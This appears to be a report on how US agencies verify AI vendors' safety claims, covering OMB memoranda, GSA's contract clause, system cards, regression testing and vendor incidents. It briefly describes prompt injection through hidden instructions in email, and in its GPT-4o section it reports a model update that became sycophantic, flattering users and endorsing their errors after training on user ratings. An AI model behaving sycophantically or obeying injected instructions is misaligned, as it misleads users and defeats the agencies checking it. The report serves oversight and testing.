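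M-26-04 covers other topics thinly because OMB tells agencies to limit additional requests to matters directly relevant to the two principles. On misuse, an agency can learn which types of output the filters restrict, but the memorandum includes no specific request for how often they work. On security, OMB does not mention prompt injection or protection of model weights, and it lists red-teaming only as a check for bias. It asks for nothing about a model's ability to help with weapons or hacking. A model could therefore satisfy every item in the memorandum and still follow an instruction an attacker had hidden in an email.

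Other federal rules fill some of this gap. M-25-22 repeats the requirement that an agency official authorize an information system before it goes into use, although this authorization, like the FedRAMP one discussed earlier, may reveal little about how the model itself behaves. M-26-04 also has a footnote that lets an agency use the vendor's disclosures more broadly when it compares bids, if the solicitation lists the relevant factors. The footnote helps only agencies that already know what to ask for. An agency that cares about prompt injection, for example, could list resistance to it as a factor and give credit for good evidence.

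In practice, the card matters most. Anthropic and OpenAI report on all five kinds of claim in their cards, so an agency that buys their models gets much more than OMB requires. If a developer's card is only two pages long, the agency may get very little information about attacks or dangerous capabilities, even though the vendor has met OMB's requirements.

### Reading one claim in a system card

A system card can cover the right subject and still leave a buyer unable to check the result. One example is OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, which refers readers to the full system card. OpenAI claims that Astra gave safer answers than GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of "challenging" requests taken from real use of its products and from human red-teaming. It calls the result a "Pareto improvement" because Astra got better both at handling unsafe requests and at not refusing harmless ones. Reporting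 both is good practice, since a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe on the first measure.

A buyer with access to both models could check the direction of this claim. It would write harmful requests and sensitive but harmless ones relevant to its own work, send them to both models under the same settings, and have staff mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The closer the models' rates of unsafe answers, the more requests the buyer would need. If Sol answers 5% of harmful requests unsafely and Astra 3%, an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.97) / 0.02², or roughly 1,500 harmful requests per model. If the rates were 10% and 3%, about 190 would be enough. A small agency could manage the smaller test but probably not the larger one.

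To repeat OpenAI's test, the buyer would need the original requests, the marking instructions, the exact version of each model, and a list of the system prompts and filters in use. It cannot collect the same requests itself, because some came from OpenAI's users. It would also need to know how OpenAI decided that a request was "challenging". If OpenAI picked requests that Sol had handled badly, some of Astra's improvement would come from the selection. An agency deciding whether to put Astra in front of the public also needs to know how often Astra fails, which the comparison "more safely than Sol" does not show.

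The date of the card matters too. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the alignment section. It clarified which evaluations it had built after training the model and warned that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A buyer needs both points because a test that did not exist during training is closer to a held-out test, and the warning applies to any agency that runs a small trial and sees nothing go wrong.

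Other developers' cards have similar problems. Anthropic corrected its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after publication, partly because several figures were labeled "Mythos" when they should have been labeled "Fable". The two products have different safeguards, so the label affects what a reader concludes. Anthropic also describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in a single card, so a vendor selling either product could submit the same document. OMB does not tell agencies to ask for a card's date or the configuration used for each score, but a contracting officer can easily ask for both.

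### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Few developers publish enough for an outsider to repeat their tests. The best evidence comes from an index that researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have compiled since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards.

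The team asked 23 companies for reports on their flagship models as of May 2025. Seven provided them, and the team compiled reports for six others from public information. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

The final average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. The scores measure disclosure, so IBM's 95 is not evidence that its model is safer.

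The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues conclude that the progress of 2024 has reversed. Companies do seem to have become less open, but the 17-point fall is not a reliable measure of how much. The team rewrote the indicators for 2025, often making them stricter, and kept only nine unchanged. It also added four companies, two of which came last. Still, some companies stopped publishing information they had published before. AI21 Labs, for instance, no longer discloses the computing power and energy used in training. Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, against 30% in 2025.

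For a public buyer, the individual indicators are more useful than the totals.

| What the company discloses | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Permitted and prohibited uses | 13 |
| A change log | 13 |
| Tests of capabilities, at release | 12 |
| Code and prompts to repeat those tests | 2 |
| Tests of risks, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts to repeat those tests | 1 |
| Tests of how well safeguards work | 3 |
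| Code and prompts to repeat those tests | 0 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Every company in the index already published the kind of use policy that M-26-04 requires, so requesting one gives agencies little they could not have downloaded. But no company reported how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a buyer could not tell how much of any benchmark score came from memorization. The models in the index are now well over a year old, and individual companies may have changed their practices since.

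Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored considerably higher than the rest and took the top three places. This may be because business customers ask harder questions. If so, a buyer as large as the US government could expect to get more disclosure by asking. But there are other explanations, such as smaller companies competing on openness because they cannot compete on capability.

### The argument over withholding

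Vendors have several reasons to withhold information. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies keep the details of their computing investment private because they see it as an advantage over rivals. They also say that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure of training data, and that a published list of a model's risks could help someone who later sues over harm. Anthropic and Google have cited security as a reason for withholding some items.

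There are also good safety reasons to keep test prompts private. Published prompts can end up in a model's training data and contaminate the test, and some may help people misuse a model. An agency that demands publication of every prompt could end up with worse tests.

A separate complaint, that the disclosure requirements are too burdensome, comes mostly from companies that sell or integrate models they did not build. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported comments on a draft of GSA's contract language from an industry group, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement. The coalition argued that "contractors can only be responsible for matters within their control" and cannot force developers to disclose what the draft required. Other companies warned that they might have to seek government contracts outside GSA.

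A reseller or small integrator cannot hand over test methods that the developer never gave it, and OMB acknowledges in M-26-04 that more information is generally available from sources closer to the developer. The agency could let the developer send it documents directly, or accept less documentation and test the finished system more heavily. If neither is possible, the agency has learned that nobody on the seller's side can support the safety claims.

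Small size is a weaker reason for disclosing less when a company develops its own models. Writer and AI21 Labs, which are far smaller than Google, ranked second and third in the index. But disclosure takes staff time, and one company declined to take part because its team was too busy.

On security, Wan and colleagues reply that eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed how they protect their model weights from theft. They believe companies can do this at the level of detail the index requires with little or no loss of security. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the index asks for and stay in business. But IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and developers that spend far more on a model can reasonably say they have more to lose from disclosure.

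Agencies can avoid much of the conflict by asking only for what they need. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) proposes planning disclosure around who will use the information and for which decisions. (Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on disclosure, and Allison-Hope consults for it.) A procurement officer needs test methods, failure rates, versions and safeguards, but rarely needs the size of a training run or the names of data suppliers, which are among companies' most closely guarded information. Vendors can report the overlap between training data and test questions as a percentage, without revealing the data. OMB similarly advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

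When an agency needs something sensitive, the vendor can show it in confidence. An agency's testers might read a sample of the prompts and marking instructions at the vendor's office without keeping copies. Vendors already accept similar arrangements, such as Anthropic's confidential summary of its penetration tests. M-25-22 also supports this approach, because contracts may not stop an agency from internally disclosing how a vendor tests or what it found. It is less clear whether "internally" includes other agencies. If it does not, each agency would have to repeat the review, and small ones may have nobody qualified to do it. Residents and journalists would also have to trust the agency's judgement, although the agency could publish what it checked and concluded.

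## The US contract clause on testing rights and model changes

OMB tells agencies what to request from vendors, but a vendor has to provide only what its contract requires. GSA has turned some of those requests into a standard contract clause, 552.239-7001, for purchases of large language models and products built on them. The clause gives agencies a fairly strong right to test a model, a weaker right to try its replacement before a switch, and no right to keep the old model.

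### From first draft to contract term

According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), GSA first circulated a draft in January 2026. A fuller draft followed in March and met heavy opposition from vendors. GSA published a revised draft on June 17, took comments until August 3, and announced the final text on September 28. The clause took effect on October 19.

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a change to an agency's purchasing rules for a whole category of contracts, made before formal rulemaking is complete. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) requires contracting officers to use a deviation's new wording in solicitations issued on or after its effective date, and allows them to use it earlier. They may also add it to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration", meaning that the vendor gets something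 in return. An agency halfway through a long contract may therefore have to pay for these rights, or wait. Public comment and formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording could change again.

The clause covers some products that OMB's M-25-22 leaves out. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, lists chatbots, agents, and document or productivity tools as covered if the language model is a material feature and handles government data. An agency that gets a model through its office software may now have testing rights under GSA's clause that it lacks under OMB's memorandum. But the clause binds only vendors that sell through GSA, so a department that signs its own agreement with a developer, as Defense did in July 2025, must negotiate its own terms.

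The table compares the three versions. The March wording comes from GSA's draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) quotes several of the main terms in the October text, and Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026) goes through the paragraphs on testing and model changes.

| Term | March draft | June draft | October text |
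|---|---|---|---|
| Automated government tests | At any time, on the system as deployed; vendor must provide the tools | Kept | Kept, but vendor need only make "best efforts" to provide the tools |
| Secrecy of benchmarks | Government owns them and need not disclose them | No reported change | Government still uses its own benchmarks |
| Documents on request | Existing commercial documents, such as system cards and bias-test methods | Exception for trade secrets | Guidance and documents where compliance depends on configuration; records of checks on subcontractors |
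| Notice of weakened safeguards or worse performance | Within seven days of identifying the change | "Material change" defined | Within seven days, for material changes |
| Access to a successor model | "Reasonable effort" to give 30 days for major versions, 15 for minor | Under a new heading, "change notification" | Same periods and similar qualifier; weaker duty if a third party retires the model |
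| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Same | At any time |
| Liability for decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, no cap | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |
| Flow-down | Contractor answers for every provider of the AI | Tied to four roles in the supply chain | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Open-weight models | No special treatment; foreign AI banned | Foreign ownership screened by risk | No exemption from foreign-control terms, unlike fully open models |

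Flow-down is a duty that the main contractor must pass on to its subcontractors. Decommissioning costs are what an agency spends to shut a system down.

Between March and October, GSA made some concessions to vendors, especially on liability and subcontractors. It kept the core testing right almost unchanged and made it easier for agencies to suspend a model. The June text allowed an agency to suspend a model "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", which implies that there must be a performance issue. Under the October text, an agency can "suspend use of the LLM at any time".

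### What an agency can test

The most valuable part of the testing paragraph is probably the wording that applies it to the system as deployed and configured for the government's users. Vendors often demonstrate a model through a separate channel, without the finished service's instructions, filters and documents. For this reason, Zava recommends trying the production channel during a pilot.

The clause, as Will quotes it, lets an agency test for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". That is broad enough to cover most claims about accuracy, refusals and resistance to attack. The clause also overrides conflicting commercial terms, so an agency could reasonably argue that it may send prompt injections to its own assistant even if the vendor's ordinary terms of service forbid customers to attack the product. The agency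 would still be wise to warn the vendor, whose security staff might otherwise cut off the account.

The right covers automated assessments, in which software sends the test questions and collects the answers. Agency staff can still mark the answers by hand. The right does not let testers inspect the model's weights, question the developer's engineers or confirm how the company protects its servers. The agency still cannot verify most claims about dangerous capabilities and company processes.

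In the March draft, GSA classed the government's benchmarks, test data and methods as government data. The vendor could not train on them or use them to improve its products for other customers, and the government did not have to reveal them. A contract can give little more protection to a held-out test that runs on the vendor's servers, but the agency still relies on the vendor to comply. If possible, an agency should keep some questions unused until it has an important decision to make.

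The change from "must provide" to "best efforts" could make testing harder. An agency cannot easily send 600 questions to a product that has only a chat window, and a vendor that tries and fails to build a better interface may still have met its duty. The agency can avoid a dispute by having bidders run a small automated test before award.

Another paragraph requires the vendor to supply a summary of the system's recorded intermediate actions, the sources it retrieved and the model to which it routed each request, which helps testers find out why an answer was wrong. A filter may send a request to an older model, as Anthropic's filters sometimes do, so a tester without the routing record could blame the wrong model. Zava notes that the duty covers only functions that the system performs and records, and that the clause itself describes the summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's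 internal reasoning".

### Thirty days with a replacement model

Suppose a benefits office uses an assistant to draft replies to residents. The vendor developed the underlying model itself and announces that a new major version will replace it in 30 days. The office has 600 past enquiries with agreed answers, which the vendor has never seen. The office can run a regression test by putting these enquiries to both the old and new versions and checking whether any answers got worse.

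| Day | What the office does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gets access to the new model and its documents; confirms in writing that this is a major version and when the old one will end |
| 1–3 | Runs the 600 enquiries on the old model, in its current configuration |
| 4–6 | Runs them on the new model with the same instructions, documents and filters |
| 7–14 | Has staff mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them |
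| 15 | Tells the vendor what kinds of error it found, without handing over the questions |
| 16–25 | Lets the vendor adjust the system, then tests again with fresh enquiries |
| 26–29 | Decides whether to switch, suspend the service or leave |
| 30 | Can no longer count on the old model |

Marking takes most of the time. Marking 1,200 answers at three minutes each takes 60 hours of staff time, or about a week for two people with few other duties. If the vendor calls the new model a minor version, the period is 15 days, and the office would finish marking one day before the old model could disappear, with no time for a correction. A vendor has some reason to call a version "minor", so an agency should define both terms in its order.

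Suppose the old model answers 552 enquiries acceptably (92%) and the new one 528 (88%). The office should look at the enquiries that only one model answered acceptably, say 45 for the old model and 21 for the new one. If the models were equally good, those 66 enquiries should split roughly evenly, like coin tosses. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the decline is probably real. The test would provide much less evidence about rare, serious failures, such as telling someone to ignore a court deadline.

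The office has limited power to act on its evidence. It can ask the vendor to fix the problem or keep the old model available for longer, but the vendor may decline. It can suspend the assistant immediately, but this would stop the new model without bringing back the old one. Staff would then have to draft the letters themselves until the office found another product.

The office can end the contract for the vendor's default only if the vendor has breached it, and a four-point decline may not be a breach. The October text calls for the vendor to make "reasonable efforts" on factual answers and sets no minimum score. If the order required acceptable answers to at least 90% of the office's test cases, the old model would pass and the new one would fail. The office could then demand a correction and, if none came, terminate for cause. On a $2 million order, it could recover up to $500,000 in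 decommissioning costs. Maven's officials also began adding performance requirements to their contracts, based on their own experience.

The clause gives an agency no right to stay on the old version beyond the evaluation period, and even that period depends on the vendor's "reasonable efforts". An agency that wants version pinning would need to secure it in the order. The March draft expressly allowed the agency and vendor to revise the paragraph on model changes when placing an order. An agency could have obtained six more months of the old model this way, but a vendor could also have negotiated to remove the 30 days. OMB already encourages agencies to negotiate a way to return to the old version. How long a developer can keep an old model running depends partly on technical constraints.

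### Changes that nobody announces

A vendor can also alter a system without replacing the model, for example by rewriting its standing instructions or loosening a filter. The agency gets no evaluation period for these changes, but the vendor must give notice within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that materially increases bias, weakens guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes answers less accurate. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and any negative effects.

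The seven days start when the vendor identifies the problem, which may be long after the change. If a vendor loosens a filter on March 1 and discovers on March 21 that the assistant now gives out dangerous advice, a notice on March 28 is on time, even though residents will have used the weakened system for almost four weeks. A vendor that doesn't test its changes may never identify the problem, and so never owe a notice.

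To protect itself, an agency can run a short version of its benchmark every week. Fifty enquiries will not reveal a small decline, but they should reveal a broken filter or a new habit of refusing ordinary questions. Zava's account of the clause describes the notice as worth copying in private contracts because a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. That possibility is also a reason to test often.

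### When someone else retires the model

In the 30-day example, the contractor controlled the model. Many agencies buy from integrators that use another company's model, and the October text gives these agencies less protection. When the developer retires a model, the integrator must tell the agency within five business days of hearing about it and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available. The clause sets no minimum evaluation period in this case.

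Zava reports that on September 30, 2026, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead. An integrator bound by the clause could have waited until October 7 to tell the agency, leaving it 54 days, which is enough for the test described above. If Anthropic had given 30 days' notice, the agency could have had only 23 days, and the integrator would have needed some of them to connect the new model to its own system.

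The agency can also lose its testing tools. OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard, a service for running tests on models, to close on the same day. An agency that kept its questions and scoring rules only in such a service would have to rebuild its test during the evaluation period. Keeping the test in a plain format on government systems is safer and also makes it easier to try a competitor's model.

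### The draft ban on refusals

The March draft also had a term that could have changed what safety evidence meant. It gave the government a licence to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies". *GSA's New AI Clause*, by the law firm Baker Botts, discusses this term under the heading "Vendor safety policies are overridden".

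The draft added that vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, so refusals learned in training would have remained. The ban seems aimed at the layers around the model, including standing instructions to decline certain subjects, filters that block requests, and account rules that forbid a use. These layers are not always easy to separate from the model, however. Jones Walker, another law firm, pointed out that most commercial systems have restrictions built in at a level that a contract cannot override.

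Agencies have legitimate reasons to want fewer refusals. A public health laboratory may need to discuss dangerous pathogens, and an investigator may need a summary of violent threats. A vendor's policy written for the public can hinder both tasks, and the vendor can usually change it without asking the agency.

GSA wrote the draft while the administration was in open conflict with Anthropic over the same issue, as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic accepted most military uses but would not drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models are not reliable enough to control weapons without human judgement, and that AI can assemble scattered personal data into surveillance on a scale the law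 did not foresee. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either use, that the law already sets the limits, and that a private company should not be able to veto military operations.

The administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the dispute went to court. According to Jones Walker, neither side had definitively won by around July 2026, and the federal appeals court in Washington was conducting an expedited review. Relations with civilian buyers have since improved. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported on October 28 that GSA had expanded its government-wide deal for Claude.

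Both sides were arguing about who decides how a model may be used. Even if the government is right about that, a buyer checking safety claims has a practical problem, because a vendor's test results describe a particular configuration. Anthropic, for example, measured far fewer harmful responses from Fable 5.1 with the claude.ai system prompt than without it. An agency that had this prompt removed could not rely on the lower figure, and it would know the higher one only because Anthropic happened to test both configurations.

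Many other safeguards have no second figure. Red-teaming of the same product's cybersecurity safeguards would be little help in judging a version without them. Removing a filter may also do more than stop unwanted refusals. A filter that blocks requests for malicious code might also catch an assistant that is following an attacker's hidden instruction. An agency that wants a safeguard removed should treat the result as a new version and test it again, starting with attacks and harmful requests.

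It is unclear whether the ban survived. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, welcomed a narrower licence in the June draft, but Jones Walker was still discussing a no-refusal term that summer. Will's account of the October text mentions neither the ban nor its removal. According to Wiley, the clause still takes precedence over a vendor's conflicting policies and terms of service, so a vendor may be unable to rely on its usage policy to justify a refusal. Agencies and vendors could settle most such cases in advance by using the order to specify which safeguards will be off, for which staff and after which tests.

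### What vendors objected to and what GSA changed

GSA held a public listening session on July 14, which the law firm Alston & Bird summarised, and received more than 75 comments over the summer. The final language includes changes that some industry groups had requested, as Robles reported, but GSA did not accept every request.

The broadest complaint was that the March draft made contractors responsible for other companies' models. Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the VA. The company would have been responsible for its AI provider's compliance with every term, even though its only agreement with that provider was a standard online contract it could not negotiate. The June draft tied the duties to four roles, which Wiley lists as developer, service provider, system integrator and system operator. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause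 Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), a law firm alert, warned that contractors would still face substantial obligations.

Vendors disagreed about who should carry the clause's duties. BSA, which represents software companies, asked GSA to limit the clause to developers because companies that only provide access to a model would probably be unable to comply. Nvidia, which develops models and publishes the weights of many of them, wrote that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA largely adopted Nvidia's approach. The duties now pass only to subcontractors that handle government data, and the main contractor must use best efforts to vet them. It can use the subcontractors' written attestations and records of its own checks to show compliance.

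This is fairer to the 200-person company, but it weakens the agency's evidence, because an attestation is another assurance from the seller's side. If the integrator runs the model on its own machines, government data never reaches the developer's servers, and the developer may owe the agency nothing under the clause, even though it is the company that knows how the model was trained and tested. The agency would then have to rely on the developer's published documents and on its own tests.

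That arrangement is common with open-weight models, and PSC called the June draft's flow-down duties unworkable for developers of these models. A company that publishes weights for anyone to download may not know that a government contractor uses them, and has no contract through which to accept new duties. In August, Will reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also worried that the draft might exclude open-source AI altogether.

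GSA answered by distinguishing fully open models, whose architecture, weights, code and data are all public, from open-weight models, which come without their training code and data. Contractors do not have to pass the foreign-control terms down to fully open models or other open-source components, but open-weight models get no such exception. Some vendors will find this too strict, because few leading developers publish their data. The distinction makes sense for verification, though, because a buyer can search the training data for its test questions and measure the overlap only if that data is available.

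Secret government benchmarks are also a risk for vendors. A vendor that cannot see the questions cannot tell whether the government marked its answers fairly, and may lose business because of a faulty test. Some tests are faulty, as OpenAI's corrected health scores showed. But a vendor that sees the questions can tune its model to them, deliberately or not. GSA kept the government's right to use its own tests and broadened the right to suspend. The June draft had already added notice and a chance to correct the problem before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

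An agency could voluntarily reduce the risk to vendors by describing its marking rules, giving the vendor a few failed answers and retiring those questions afterwards. If a result is disputed, an outside evaluator could repeat the marking without giving the vendor the full set of questions.

Several commenters also disliked the "unbiased AI principles", which carried over the political neutrality requirements of M-26-04. The March draft told vendors to keep their systems free of "ideological dogmas", a standard that is hard to test because people disagree about what counts. GSA removed most of this language. The vendor must now make reasonable efforts to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete. These requirements are easier to test because an agency can write some questions with known answers and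 others with no settled answer, then count how often the model is wrong or overconfident. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time.

GSA also reduced the financial risk and the paperwork. According to Crowell & Moring, the June draft is the first to cap decommissioning costs, and it exempts trade secrets from the documents an agency can request. The exemption is understandable, but a vendor could try to claim that it covers test methods and failure rates. An agency that needs those should name them in the solicitation, before it awards the contract.

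Vendors got less of what they wanted on scope and timing. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, the June draft had exempted AI embedded in common commercial products, and BSA wanted a wider exemption. GSA instead expressly included document and productivity tools in the clause, although it excluded AI that a contractor uses only internally. PSC asked for a phased introduction, partly to protect smaller companies, but the clause took effect three weeks after GSA announced the final text.

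The final clause still departs from ordinary commercial practice, most obviously by overriding vendors' standard terms. A GSA spokesperson quoted by Will replied in general terms that the revisions "improve commercial workability" and reduce duplicated work. Whether the clause is now workable depends partly on how often agencies use it. A vendor that sells to 30 agencies could have to provide access and support for 30 different benchmarks, even though many of the questions would be the same.

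### The first weeks in force

No agency has publicly reported testing, suspending or terminating a model under the clause. This is unsurprising because the clause had been in force for less than seven weeks in early December 2026 and applies automatically only to new solicitations. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) found that some commenters on the drafts were relieved by the final version but still worried about how it would work in practice.

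The clause could spread quickly through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, the catalogue of preapproved vendors that FEMA used to buy its planning tool. According to Wiley, GSA intended to include the AI clause in a periodic update to the Schedule's standard contract terms, scheduled for November 6. An agency in FEMA's position would then have the right to run its own tests, but it would still need to write a performance standard into the order to make the vendor improve the tool.

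Pricing will also affect how much agencies test. MeriTalk reported that GSA's expanded deal for Claude replaces introductory per-user prices with charges based on consumption, at a 40% discount. Each test question will therefore add to the bill, whereas under per-user pricing an extra thousand cost the agency little or nothing. The added cost is likely to be small for a few hundred short questions but could become significant for an agent that works through long files. An agency that wants to test every week should specify in its order who pays for the tests.

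## When a model changes after purchase: GPT-4o and Claude in 2025

A vendor can warn an agency that a model has got worse only if the vendor has noticed the problem. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that did well in the company's tests but flattered users, and withdrew it within days. That August and September, faults in Anthropic's servers degraded Claude's answers for weeks, although Anthropic had not changed the models. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own accounts, in which they are fairly frank about which checks failed.

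### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out the GPT‑4o update in ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem in user feedback and other signals. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

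OpenAI traced the behaviour to the last stage of training, in which the model writes answers, receives scores for them, and learns to write more answers like the high-scoring ones. The update added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

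Before launch, the new version generally did well on OpenAI's tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI's safety tests focused mainly on malicious users, with some questions about suicide and health. A small group of ChatGPT users tried the new version and seemed to like it. But OpenAI judged this trial by ratings, preferences and usage, which are similar to the signal that had pushed the model towards flattery, so the trial was unlikely to reveal the problem. The expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, came closest to catching it when some of them reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy but had no launch test for it, and it made what it later described as "the wrong call" by trusting the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions.

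OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said that problems such as hallucination and deception, which it had mostly measured to track progress, could now block a release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. It had not publicised this update because it expected little visible change, so an agency using ChatGPT had no particular reason to run a test that week.

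The incident also shows that an agency should test whether a model agrees with users who are wrong. Suppose a caseworker wrongly tells an assistant that a claimant's savings make her ineligible, and asks it to confirm. A sycophantic model may agree even if it would have answered a neutral question correctly. Adding more neutral questions to the test will not reveal this fault, but the agency can ask each question twice, once neutrally and once with the user insisting on a wrong answer, and count how often the model agrees with the wrong answer.

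Buyers want version pinning because of incidents like this. The update went to ChatGPT, where OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all under the same name. Developers using the API can choose a dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. An agency whose software requested that version would presumably have kept the November 2024 model throughout.

### The server faults that degraded Claude

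A dated model name would have done little to protect an agency from the faults that affected Claude. McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic's own account, describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models. Anthropic serves Claude on chips made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and tries to give users the same quality on all three.

| Fault | What went wrong | Models | Dates in 2025 |
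|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4, with the last fixes by September 18 |
| Corrupted output | Misconfigured servers sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or errors in code | Opus 4 and 4.1; Sonnet 4 | August 25–28; August 25 to September 2 |
| Compiler | The software that prepares the model for Google's chips sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | Haiku 3.5; probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From late August to September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 |

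The routing fault initially sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong server. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. After one request was misrouted, later messages in the same conversation usually were too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

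An agency's exposure to the faults depended heavily on where it had bought Claude. The misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two faults affected neither platform. Buyers cannot assume that buying through a cloud provider will always be safer, but these differences are another reason to test a model through the same provider their staff will use.

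The compiler fault shows how a model with unchanged weights can give worse answers. To write text, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picks from the most likely ones. The chips did some of this arithmetic at higher precision than the rest, so different steps could give different results for which token was most likely, and that token could be dropped. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a related problem. Its engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. The removal exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, which meant the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

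Complaints surged on August 29, 24 days after the routing fault began, and Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4. McAllister gives several reasons for the delay. Anthropic's tests missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and nobody immediately connected the surge in complaints with a routine traffic change made the same day. Anthropic thanked users in its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), for the detailed reports that had helped it find the faults.

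Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests, which it said it would run continuously on the servers that customers use. It also replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quoted a comment by Mike Hearn, a software developer who thought this response relied too heavily on testing the model's answers. He pointed to an "apparent absence of unit tests", the small automatic checks that programmers write for individual pieces of code. A buyer cannot run such checks on a vendor's servers, but it can ask whether the vendor runs them.

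Anthropic fixed at least one later fault much faster. In November 2025 it corrected degraded answers from Haiku 4.5 after about 20 hours, according to IsDown's *Degraded outputs quality from Haiku 4.5* (2025), a copy of the company's notice. One case does not show that detection has generally improved.

### What has to stay the same

Vendors sometimes answer complaints about declining quality by saying that the model has not changed. Willison (2024) quotes Jason Clinton of Anthropic responding to complaints about Claude 3: "The model file never changes and is immutable once loaded". Clinton added that every server ran exactly the same software. The 2025 faults arose because servers differed in their chips and configuration, so an unchanged model file did not guarantee consistent quality.

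For an agency, a model version is the same only if its weights, settings, hidden instructions, filters, routing and serving software are all the same. The last four are easy to leave out of a contract because the model's name doesn't identify them.

Changes to settings and instructions caused problems in Claude Code in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the company had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. A separate bug repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning, which made it forgetful. Anthropic also told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from this instruction, but one test in a broader set that Anthropic ran later showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after adding it. Agencies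 that used the same models through the API were unaffected.

The table shows which parts of a version customers can hold fixed today on a hosted service.

| Part | What a customer can fix |
|---|---|
| Weights | Usually, by choosing an exact version through an API or a cloud provider |
| Hidden instructions | Yes, if the agency writes its own through the API; no, in finished products such as ChatGPT |
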